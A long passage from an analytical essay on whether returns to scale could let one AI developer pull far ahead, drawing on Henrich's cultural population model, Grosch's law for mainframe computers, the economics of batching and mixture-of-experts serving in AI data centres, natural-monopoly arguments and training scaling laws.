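If culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the threshold may have been in the number of people who learned from one another. Henrich proposed a model of this in 2004 to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded, with about 24 items. They no longer used bone tools or caught fish, though their ancestors had done both.

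In the model, each of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and by luck or insight a few do better than the person they copied. If β measures how widely the results vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what people lose in copying. The second is the gain from having a best performer to learn from, and it grows with *N* because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Skill increases only if the population is larger than

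critical population = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 people. If the skill is harder and α is nine times β, it needs about 4,600. A group that falls below the required size gradually loses the skill, even though nobody's brain has changed.

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many groups that exchange migrants, and found that more contact between groups had the same effect as more people. They compared the model with estimates of ancient populations based on genetic data. By these estimates, Europe was about as densely populated when complex tools and art became common there, about 45,000 years ago, as sub-Saharan Africa was when similar objects first appeared, about 90,000 years ago. Population could therefore explain the timing in both places without any improvement in the brain.

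Critics have attacked both models. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, in line with a pattern among other hunter-gatherers, so a shrunken population wasn't needed to explain them. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the models link population to culture only under implausible conditions. For example, everyone has to be able to identify and copy the best performer, whereas in many societies children learn mostly from their parents. They also found that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. For instance, Richard Klein and Teresa Steele found larger shells at the older South African sites, which suggests that fewer people were gathering shellfish when the population should have been growing.

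The Pacific islands fit the theory better. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times the population but about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, a scaling exponent of about 0.3, so even here the returns to population diminish steeply.

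Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues showed players how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game, then let them learn from one another in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The larger groups forgot less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to retain both skills. But when Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes in a 2019 study, the planes improved over successive generations only when each person saw the work of one predecessor, not two or four. The researchers suggested that several designs were too many to remember and compare. Derex and Boyd found in 2016 that groups of six produced more complex inventions if only some members were in contact at any one time, because fully connected groups settled too early on the same approach. Group size matters under some conditions,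 but how people share what they know can matter as much, and there is no good evidence for one critical size.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

If better individual brains explain human dominance, a single larger AI could have an advantage that no number of smaller ones would match. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo thinks that humans overtook chimpanzees as a collective, but he also expects a person with a brain twice as large to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a single brain fit together more efficiently. Nobody has been able to test this. Yudkowsky offers a chess game as evidence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. He won after 62 moves and four months. But few of his opponents were strong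 players, they chose moves by majority vote, and Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading their discussions.

If culture explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees, a larger population of AIs looks more promising than a larger single AI, although measurements of AI agent teams are better evidence on this than Tasmania is. Software can be copied exactly, so in Henrich's model α is zero and the critical population falls below one, meaning that no group of AIs would be too small to keep its skills. Larger groups would still improve faster, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of *N*. In the model, a developer running 1,000 copies would improve about 1.4% faster in each round than a rival running 900.

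AI systems also start with human culture in their training data. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI, though they suggest that some other missing ability, such as long-term memory, might. Yudkowsky had earlier considered whether the benefits of culture come only once, so that going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what each individual learns might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. As a counterexample, he pointed to the printing press, which seems to have brought a second large gain long after speech and writing. AIs that could pass whole skills to one another might bring a third, but any developer with similar software could have it too.

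If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because natural selection began to favour different abilities, the comparable advantage in AI would go to whoever first trains for a valuable ability that everyone else has neglected. That developer would not need a larger AI, a larger population or the most compute.

Humans also kept their lead because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions and their brains were not growing to match ours. That doesn't apply to AI companies, which learn from one another and all keep adding compute. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That equals five successive fourfold increases, each about as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, a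 rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about ten months.

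## Mainframe computers and Grosch's law

From the 1950s to the 1970s, many people who sold or bought computers believed that computing had strongly increasing returns to size. Their claim was more definite than anything in the debate about brains, because it came with an exponent that anyone could check against prices. Herbert Grosch, one of IBM's first scientists, proposed that a computer's speed grows as the square of its price:

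speed = constant × price²

A machine that is 100 times as fast therefore costs 10 times as much, so each calculation on it costs a tenth as much.

Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, quotes Grosch's 1953 illustration of the rule in *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, a post on his blog, The Shape of Code. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a large computer did a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Each multiplication was 100 times cheaper on the large computer, so by Grosch's rule the computer should have been 10,000 times as fast. That would put the desk calculator at 100 multiplications an hour, or one every 36 seconds, a believable pace for a clerk.

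Grosch's law is about economies of scale, so it gives the owner of a large machine cheaper calculations but not more capable ones.

### One large machine for everyone

Suppose ten firms each buy a computer of speed 1. If they pool their money, they can buy one machine of speed 100, and each firm gets ten times as much calculation for the same money. Now suppose that two companies sell computing to the public and one can afford a machine that costs 10% more. Its machine is 21% faster, so its calculations cost 9% less. It can undercut its rival, win customers and buy a still larger machine. A small lead in size could grow this way until one company supplied everyone.

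Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly. John Stuart Mill noticed in 1848 that London could get gas and water more cheaply without competing sets of pipes. In 1966 the US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into how computers and telephone networks depended on each other, and people began to ask whether computing should become a regulated public utility, like electricity. Customers would share one large machine over telephone lines, an arrangement called time-sharing.

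Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, looked for evidence that such a utility would be efficient. He examined the costs of 1,039 computer installations in the US government, including staff, supplies and air conditioning. Installations with twice the machine rent cost only about 70% more to run in total. If a machine's speed also grew as the square of its rent, an installation's speed would grow as its total cost to the power 2.6. Selwyn then studied nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms, assuming that the sizes that survive in a market are the efficient ones. He concluded that the firms behaved as if economies of scale were real, and that the most efficient size might be larger than any machine on sale.

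But most computers in use were small, and Selwyn found several reasons why. Firms wanted to control their own machines, and some didn't trust an outside supplier with their data, especially if competitors used the same computer. Almost every firm had programs written for its own needs, and moving them to another type of machine was expensive. Sharing a computer also meant paying for extra hardware, communication lines and software, and the software for one large time-sharing system might cost $6 million to write. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch* reports Grosch's joke that minicomputers, the smaller and cheaper machines that followed, were the methadone with which users hoped to give up "the heroin of time-sharing".

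### Fitting the exponent

Grosch had very little data when he chose the exponent. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting "my paltry points" on scrap graph paper in 1949 or 1950. The points included logarithm tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and a few very large one-off machines such as ENIAC, whose costs he could only guess.

Kenneth Knight ran a much larger test in 1966, using 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. He estimated how many operations each could perform per second from its arithmetic speed, its memory and the time it spent waiting for data. He made separate estimates for scientific and commercial work, based on the mix of instructions in real programs. Then he compared speed with rent. His model used one slope for all the years from 1950 to 1962 but let the line shift from one period to the next, so that technical progress would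 not look like an effect of size.

Knight found that rent grew as speed to the power 0.52 for scientific work and 0.46 for commercial work. Equivalently, speed grew as rent to the power 1.9 and 2.2 respectively, very close to Grosch's guess. When Knight repeated the analysis on 63 machines from 1963 to 1967, the exponents for speed were even higher. Jones refitted both datasets in *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (The Shape of Code, 2016).

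| Machines | Fitted by | Exponent, scientific work | Exponent, commercial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to early 1960s | Knight | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1950 to early 1960s | Jones | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1963–1967 | Knight | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1963–1967 | Jones | about 2.9 | about 2.9 |

All of these exponents are well above 1, but only some are near 2. Jones could not reproduce Knight's figure for early scientific work and thought that either he or Knight had made a big mistake. In 2025 he returned to the data and pointed out that Knight's method fitted the same slope to every year. When Jones fitted each year separately, the results were not close to Grosch's law. He thinks Knight's result gave the law early support by luck, and that researchers then spent years checking for an exponent of 2.

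In another test, in 1966, Martin Solomon compared the rents of five models, all from IBM's System/360 range, with the time each needed for standard tasks. His results, given in Musgrave (1973), *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers*, imply that speed grew as rent to the power 2.0 for multiplying matrices, 2.1 for square roots, 1.6 for a mix of scientific instructions and 1.5 for scanning data. The fit was almost perfect, but there were only five data points. Musgrave found this body of evidence less convincing than similar work on other industries, and he criticised Knight for discarding machines that cost much more than the first fit predicted. Knight did this deliberately, to describe the best machines available each year, but it made the relation look tidier than it was across the whole market.

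### How the same prices can give different exponents

Mixing machines of different ages can create a square law where none exists. Suppose that speed is exactly proportional to price in any one year, and that technical progress then makes every machine ten times as fast for the same money. If an old machine costing $1 million has a speed of 1, a new one costing $10 million has a speed of 100. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 2, although the true exponent was 1 in both years. If the new machines are the small ones, the error goes the other way and hides real economies of scale. Knight's shifting lines corrected for most of this error, but Grosch's scrap of paper, which included both logarithm tables and electronic computers, did not correct for it at all.

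The result also depends on whether the researcher predicts speed from price or price from speed. Real machines don't lie exactly on a line, so the two methods disagree. Let *r* be the correlation between the logarithms of speed and price, and suppose the logarithms of speed are *k* times as spread out as those of price. Then

exponent when predicting speed from price = r × k

exponent when predicting price from speed = k / r

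If *r* is 0.7 and *k* is 1.5, the first method gives 1.05 and the second gives 2.14. One researcher could therefore report constant returns while another confirmed Grosch's law using data on the same machines.

Predicting price from speed is the worse choice if the speeds contain errors, because those errors push the exponent up. Knight used this method, and his speeds were estimates. For example, he decided how much memory mattered by asking 43 engineers, programmers and other experts. A rough calculation from his published standard errors suggests that predicting speed from price would have given about 1.7 for scientific work and 1.5 for commercial work, instead of 1.9 and 2.2. Returns would still be increasing, but less steeply. Discarding the overpriced machines probably raised *r* and so lowered *k / r*, which may be one reason Jones's exponent for early scientific work is so much higher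 than Knight's.

All these studies used prices, and this remaining problem can't be fixed by any choice of method. Sellers choose their prices, which may not follow the cost of building the machines. Grosch wrote that his line fitted for decades partly because manufacturers used it to set prices, which made it "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Knight suspected something similar. Solomon's five machines all came from IBM, so their near-perfect fit could easily reflect a pricing rule. Selwyn accepted that a manufacturer might set prices by performance within its own range, but thought there were enough competing suppliers to make this unlikely across the industry.

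Calculations were cheaper for customers on the large machine, whatever the cause. But if IBM's pricing produced the exponent, the exponent is not evidence about the returns to size in any other technology.

### The law stops working

By the end of the 1970s, the pattern was breaking down. *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* (1979) found that prices were still predictable for large general-purpose computers but not for small business computers. It dismissed single measures such as Grosch's law as too simple to be meaningful.

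Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, suggested that the law still held among machines of similar size and power, but not between classes. For example, suppose a small computer has a speed of 1 if it costs $10,000 and 4 if it costs $20,000. A mainframe has a speed of 100 if it costs $1 million and 400 if it costs $2 million. Doubling the price quadruples the speed within either class. But moving from the cheapest small computer to the cheapest mainframe multiplies both price and speed by 100, so returns between the classes are constant. The $20,000 computer also does twice as much calculation per dollar as the $1 million mainframe.

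A reply the next year, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986), found that the slope differed between classes and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. It also found that accounting for whether a machine was made by IBM or was IBM-compatible helped explain prices, further evidence that prices reflected more than engineering.

Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and concluded that computing had constant returns to scale. A reader objected in *ACM Forum* (1988) that Mendelson had assumed constant returns and then presented them as a finding. If so, his paper is weak evidence by itself, but other studies also found no economies of scale. *Computer hardware performance* (1989) found none among mainframes and large minicomputers sold from 1981 to 1985, using two methods and both purchase and lease prices. *Some new results in testing for economies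 of scale in computing* (1992) found that calculations cost more on larger machines in data from 1988.

Jones thinks the public data from the years after Knight's study are too sparse to establish reliably when the economies of scale disappeared. They persisted in some server series. Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond (2005), in *Enterprise computing*, tested servers on simulated business transactions and analysed each product series separately, whereas earlier researchers had grouped machines into arbitrary classes. At least two series had economies of scale, at least two had constant returns and at least two had diseconomies. Price rose most steeply at the top of the performance range, so buyers paid a premium for the fastest servers, the opposite of what Grosch had predicted.

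### Cheap chips

The microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, let manufacturers achieve economies of scale by making many copies of a small product rather than by building large computers. Suppose a processor costs $50 million to design. If the manufacturer builds 100 large computers, the design adds $500,000 to the cost of each. If it makes ten million chips, the design adds $5 to each. The second manufacturer has enormous economies of scale, and someone who buys a single chip gets most of the benefit.

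Grosch argued that a $5,000 desktop computer would soon run out of work unless its owner added disks, more memory, printers and software, and that the complete system would cost far more. This was a fair objection to comparing a bare processor with a whole installation. But according to The Shape of Code, microprocessors had still wiped out the processors in mainframes and minicomputers by the early 1990s. Owners of large modern systems still save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines.

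### Why the largest owner did not overtake everyone

Even in the years when the law seemed to work, it failed for the most powerful machines. Knight identified three exceptions: the SAGE air-defence computers, the Univac LARC and IBM's Stretch. Each set a record for speed, but at a high cost per operation. By his figures for scientific work, Stretch was 3.8 times as fast as the IBM 7090, which had appeared 18 months earlier, but its rent was 4.7 times as high, so each calculation cost about 23% more. If speed had risen with the square of rent, Stretch would have been 22 times as fast.

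Knight explained that the size and speed engineers can achieve are limited at any given time, and that computing power becomes very expensive near those limits. Grosch's law described the middle of the market, where a buyer could move up to a larger machine that engineers already knew how to build well. A buyer trying to get ahead of everyone else had to go beyond that range, where returns diminished.

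The square law did lengthen a large buyer's lead. If the speed available at a given price grows by a factor *g* each year, a rival with a fraction *r* of the leader's budget can buy the leader's present speed after

delay in years = 2 × ln(1/r) / ln(g)

The 2 is Grosch's exponent, so the wait is twice as long as it would be under constant returns. Knight reported that scientific calculation per dollar improved by 81% a year on average, although his fitted lines imply a compound rate closer to 55%. At these rates, a rival with a 10% smaller budget was four to six months behind, and one with a tenth of the budget was eight to eleven years behind. But the smaller buyer could match the leader's cost per calculation in half that time. Progress continued for so long that its effect became far larger than any advantage from size. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*,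 estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people calculated by hand.

A rival didn't have to wait, because IBM and its competitors rented their large machines to anyone who could pay. Unlike Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, IBM made its money by supplying its best tools to other industries. It came to dominate the computer market, but its customers and their competitors both got the cheap calculations.

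Cheaper calculation also made little difference to most owners' total costs. Selwyn noted that many firms saw no reason to share a machine because computing was such a small part of their expenses. If a firm spends 1% of its budget on computing, a tenfold fall in the price of calculation saves it only 0.9% of its budget.

An AI company that spends most of its money on compute would gain much more from the same fall in price, and it could keep its best system for its own use. Even so, under a square law, it would have to spend 3.2 times as much as its rival to get ten times as much compute.

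## The cost of computing in today's AI data centres

A modern AI data centre contains thousands of identical chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Grosch's law does not apply here, because an operator who wants ten times as much computing buys about ten times as many chips. A large operator may still get more for each dollar by paying less for chips and power, keeping its chips busier, dividing the cost of training a model among more users, or handling many users' requests together. Handling requests together saves by far the most, and a fairly small company can get nearly all of that saving.

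### Buying chips and keeping them busy

Chip makers and power companies rarely publish what their largest customers pay, so the size of bulk discounts is hard to know. The gap between owning and renting gives a rough idea. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that a third of the price of renting a GPU is the cloud company's markup. An owner would then get 50% more computing than a renter for the same money. But a company that already owns its GPUs does not save the markup again by doubling in size.

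The age of the chips matters more. AI models read and write text in fragments called tokens. For the same model at the same speed, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.59 on Nvidia's H100 chips and $0.082 on the newer GB200, about a seventh as much. A buyer large enough to get the new chips first has an advantage until Nvidia supplies everyone else.

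Large operators can also leave a smaller share of their chips idle. Suppose requests arrive at random, 100 a second on average. The number typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so the operator might keep 30% spare capacity to handle nearly every busy second. At 10,000 requests a second, the variation is about 100, so 3% spare capacity is enough. This hundredfold growth cuts the cost of each request by about a fifth, while another hundredfold would cut it by less than 3%.

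Real demand is less random than this, because people in the same region sleep at the same time. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its own service, describes how the company deals with the problem. Over one day, DeepSeek used 278 servers at peak and about 227 on average, each with eight GPUs. At night it moved the spare servers to research and training. If it had left them idle, each token would have cost about 23% more. Any company that both trains and runs models can do the same.

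### Sharing one reading of the model

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. To write one token, a chip reads the weights from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. By Erdil's figures, an H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second and do about 1,000 trillion operations a second. It therefore takes 4.8 milliseconds to read a small model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so a chip serving a single user spends very little of its time calculating.

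Operators solve this by batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for many users' next tokens. If *b* is the number of users in the batch, the time for one step is whichever is larger of

reading time = bytes of weights / reading speed

arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × b / calculating speed

For an H100, the two are equal at about 300 users. Another user adds almost no time below that number, but above it each new user adds more arithmetic and the cost per token stops falling. The table applies the formula to the small model, assuming the chip costs $2 an hour.

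| Users in the batch | Time for one step | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | $2.69 |
| 10 | 4.8 ms | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | $0.027 |
| 300 | 4.8 ms | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 16 ms | $0.009 |

Actual costs are higher because chips don't reach their full speed in practice, but the pattern holds and the saving from batching is enormous. An operator gets the full saving with only about 300 people using this model at the same moment. With 3,000, it runs ten copies and pays the same per token. *Minions* (2025) puts the point where arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights at more than 100 users for most models and hardware. Someone who runs a model at home can't fill a batch that size.

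Batching saves much less on long documents. For each user, the chips store intermediate results (the key-value cache) from all the text so far and read them back for every new token. Users share the weights but not the cache. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, the weights take up 244 billion bytes. At 100,000 tokens of text, one user's cache takes up 36 billion bytes, so with more than about seven users the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. Reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens written, however many customers the operator has.

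### Models built from many experts

Many recent models divide most of their weights among specialist parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses just 37 billion at a time, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. Each layer of the model has 256 of these experts to choose from, and each token goes to eight of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it makes batching harder because different users' tokens need different experts. If tokens choose experts at random, Erdil's formula for the average number that the chips must read is

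experts read = 256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^b)

One user needs 8 experts. A batch of 100 users needs about 245, nearly all of the model's experts, but each expert handles tokens from only about three users. For 300 users to share each expert, the batch must contain about 9,600 users, 32 times as many as an ordinary model needs.

DeepSeek therefore spreads the model over many chips. It generates answers on units of 144 GPUs, with each GPU holding two of a layer's specialist experts plus one expert that every token uses. Separate units of 32 GPUs process users' prompts. On the day DeepSeek described, the whole service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, at a cost of $87,072 if each GPU rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek calculated that charging its R1 price for every token would have earned a profit of 545% on that cost, though it said its real income was much lower.

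A company with a seventh of DeepSeek's traffic could pay about the same per token, because it could fill one of the 144-GPU units. The Decoder reports that each server generated about 14,800 tokens a second. At that speed, DeepSeek's output for the day would occupy about 131 servers, or seven units.

An outside team soon showed that even less hardware was enough. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the free program SGLang, describes running DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s in a commercial cloud. With 72 chips generating answers, each server produced 5.2 times as many tokens as it did when the team split the chips into groups of 16. Better software explains part of that gain, but the team attributes much of it to the larger batches that fit when each chip holds fewer weights. In a test that simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques,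 the 72 chips came within 6.6% of the output per server that DeepSeek got from 144. So 72 chips gave most of the saving, and doubling the number added very little. Renting 96 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs about $1.7 million a year, which a great many companies can afford.

Erdil's full model of these costs points the same way. It looks for the best arrangement for customers who will pay extra for speed.

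| Model | GPUs per copy | Users in the batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

The GPT-4 row relies on an unofficial description of the model. The batches are smaller than the cheapest size because larger batches make each user wait longer.

Someone with no other users can run the same model and get equally good answers, but each answer costs far more. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 runs on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. If that server ran continuously for four years, its tokens would cost about $4 per million before electricity, 20 times the $0.20 that LMSYS reports for its 96 chips.

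### What gets worse with size

When an operator splits a model over more chips, each chip has fewer weights to read, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time to write one token with *N* chips is

time per token = A × (√N − 1) + R / N

where *R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights and *A* measures the delay from communication. For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, *R* is about 42 milliseconds and *A* about 0.64. With 8 chips, a user gets about 155 tokens a second. The maximum is 234, with 26 chips. With 100 chips the speed is back down to about 160, and the operator is paying for 74 more chips than it takes to go faster.

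Larger models are also slower. Erdil finds that the speed of an ordinary model falls roughly with the square root of its number of weights, so a model 100 times as large generates text at about a tenth of the speed. Faster connections between chips help: Zhao and colleagues calculate that a common type of network limits DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, while a rack of 72 GPUs with links 18 times as fast could in theory allow about 1,200. Dividing experts among more chips also makes it harder to spread the work evenly, and all the chips have to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek and SGLang reduce this problem by keeping extra copies of the most heavily used experts.

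Training has a harder version of the same problem, because one training run may use tens of thousands of chips that all depend on one another. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. If chips fail at the same rate in larger clusters, 100,000 of them would have an interruption every half hour and a million would have one every three minutes. If each interruption stops training for ten minutes, the 16,384-chip cluster loses about 5% of its time, the 100,000-chip cluster 25% and the million-chip cluster 77%. Meta kept its run going more than 90% of the time, and engineers can shorten the stops or let the rest of a cluster carry on without the broken part. But they have to keep improving these methods just to prevent larger clusters from losing a larger share of their time.

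A developer can't avoid the problem by using fewer chips for longer, because a long run starts with older chips and methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, larger budgets and more efficient methods together multiply the effective compute available by about ten each year. If a developer fixes its chips and methods at the start, a run that takes *T* years and must finish on a given date achieves an amount proportional to

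T × 10^(−T)

This is largest when *T* is about 0.43 years, or five months. A year-long run that finishes on the same day achieves 37% less. Larger runs therefore need more chips working at once.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates how large training runs can get. It finds that a three-month run of more than about 10^28 operations, 100 times the largest run at the time, would waste a significant share of the chips' time on moving data within and between them. Above 10^31 operations, a three-month run would be impossible. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, developers would reach the lower limit in late 2027 and the higher one in about 2032. Better connections might raise the limits a hundredfold at most, though changes to the shape of the models or the way they train could allow much larger runs. If the limits hold, they will help developers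 who are behind, because the leader will reach them first.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. Another 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 operations, limited mainly by the supply of power and chips. A million GPUs at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, would use as much electricity as about 1.1 million American homes. An operator that wants this much power in one place may have to wait for new power stations and transmission lines, while a small operator can go wherever there is spare power. But a company that already has a large grid connection has an advantage while its competitors wait. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists electricity generation and grid connections as potential sources of market power.

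### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The remaining saving comes from training a model once and selling it many times. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Suppose another model costs the same to train and $1 per million tokens to run.

| Tokens sold over the model's life | Training cost per million | Total cost per million |
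|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $13.00 | $14.00 |
| 100 trillion | $1.30 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.13 | $1.13 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.01 | $1.01 |

For comparison, DeepSeek would produce about 61 trillion tokens a year at the rate of the day it described. The saving from more customers is large at first and almost gone by the last row. In practice it returns with each new model, because developers keep spending more on training. A company with twice as many customers can spend twice as much on its next model and charge each customer the same, so an advantage in customers becomes an equal, but not larger, advantage in training compute.

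Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs create a "growing force towards natural monopoly". Suppose AI companies together earn $20 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support ten companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples each year, about as fast as spending on training compute has grown, while earnings double, the market can support only four companies after two years. If earnings grow faster than costs, it can support more than ten, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know which will grow faster. They think the pressure from rising costs contributed to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of three smaller AI firms, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai.

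So far, companies have entered this market faster than they have left it. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. According to the OECD, the number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Many of these developers are far behind the frontier, so a better measure is how many offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays in this group for only a few months.

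This is strong evidence against a monopoly today, but weaker evidence about the future. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few companies took over. They report that the prices of leading models in 2024 barely covered the cost of running them, which would leave little to pay for training. Developers can keep prices that low only while investors or other businesses support them. Chip and cloud suppliers are also far more concentrated than AI developers. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD expects the five largest American technology firms to spend $660 billion on capital projects in 2026.

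A natural monopoly would still be very different from a sudden jump in capability. A company that pays 20% less per calculation can buy 25% more compute for the same money, but when compute grows fivefold a year, that is a lead of only about seven weeks. If one of five equal companies took over all the others' customers and spent all the combined income on training, it would have five times the compute that each had before. That lead would be much more serious, equal to about a year of growth, but the company would have to win those customers first, and competitors and governments could see it happening.

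## Larger training runs and sudden new skills

A company that spends more on compute can train a larger model on more text. Researchers have measured how much better the model then predicts text, but few other questions in this debate have measured answers. The value of that improvement is much less certain.

### How loss falls with compute

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a text, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it a 90% chance has a loss of about 0.11.

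Loss falls very regularly as training compute grows. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula based on experiments that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. More compute reduces only the avoidable loss, which is the part above 1.7. The 1.7 remains because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word a writer will choose.

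| Training compute (operations) | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)). Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier scaling law in 2020 with an exponent of only about 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

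The two laws disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan's law has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss. In the later formula, the whole loss also falls with an exponent of about 0.05 for fairly small training runs (10^19 to 10^21 operations). By either law, a slightly larger run reduces loss very little. Even with the larger exponent, a developer with 10% more compute than its rival has about 1.5% less avoidable loss.

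### Are these poor returns?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces his essays on the cost of AI progress, Toby Ord writes that the scaling laws show "extremely poor returns to scale". He is clearly right if capability means the inverse of avoidable loss, because the scaling exponent is then only 0.155.

Poor returns can still bring fast progress if the input grows fast enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which includes the effect of better methods, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, developers halve the avoidable loss about every two years if the exponent is 0.155, and about every six years if it is 0.05. But rivals benefit from much of the same growth, so it does little to widen the gaps between them.

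A more serious objection is that a model's loss doesn't measure its value to buyers. One reader in the discussion pointed Ord to an OpenAI blog post, and took it to mean that the value of models rises exponentially along with their costs. But the reader added that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much in wages, a model that can do it isn't worth more than twice the cost. The reader thought this reasoning was too simple, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how value changes with capability.

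Under the scaling law, returns increase only if halving the avoidable loss makes a model more than 90 times as valuable. A gain that large is possible if the model goes from almost never completing a valuable job to usually completing it, but it is hard to believe if the model was already useful.

Test scores can't settle the matter either. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. At high levels of compute, the curve rises only one or two percentage points with each tenfold increase, and it levels off near 95%. But any score with a maximum of 100% has to level off eventually, even if models are still improving quickly at things the test doesn't cover.

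### How steady progress can produce a sudden skill

Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. An improvement of about five percentage points on single steps would therefore look like a jump from almost no success to about 90% on a test that counts only completed tasks.

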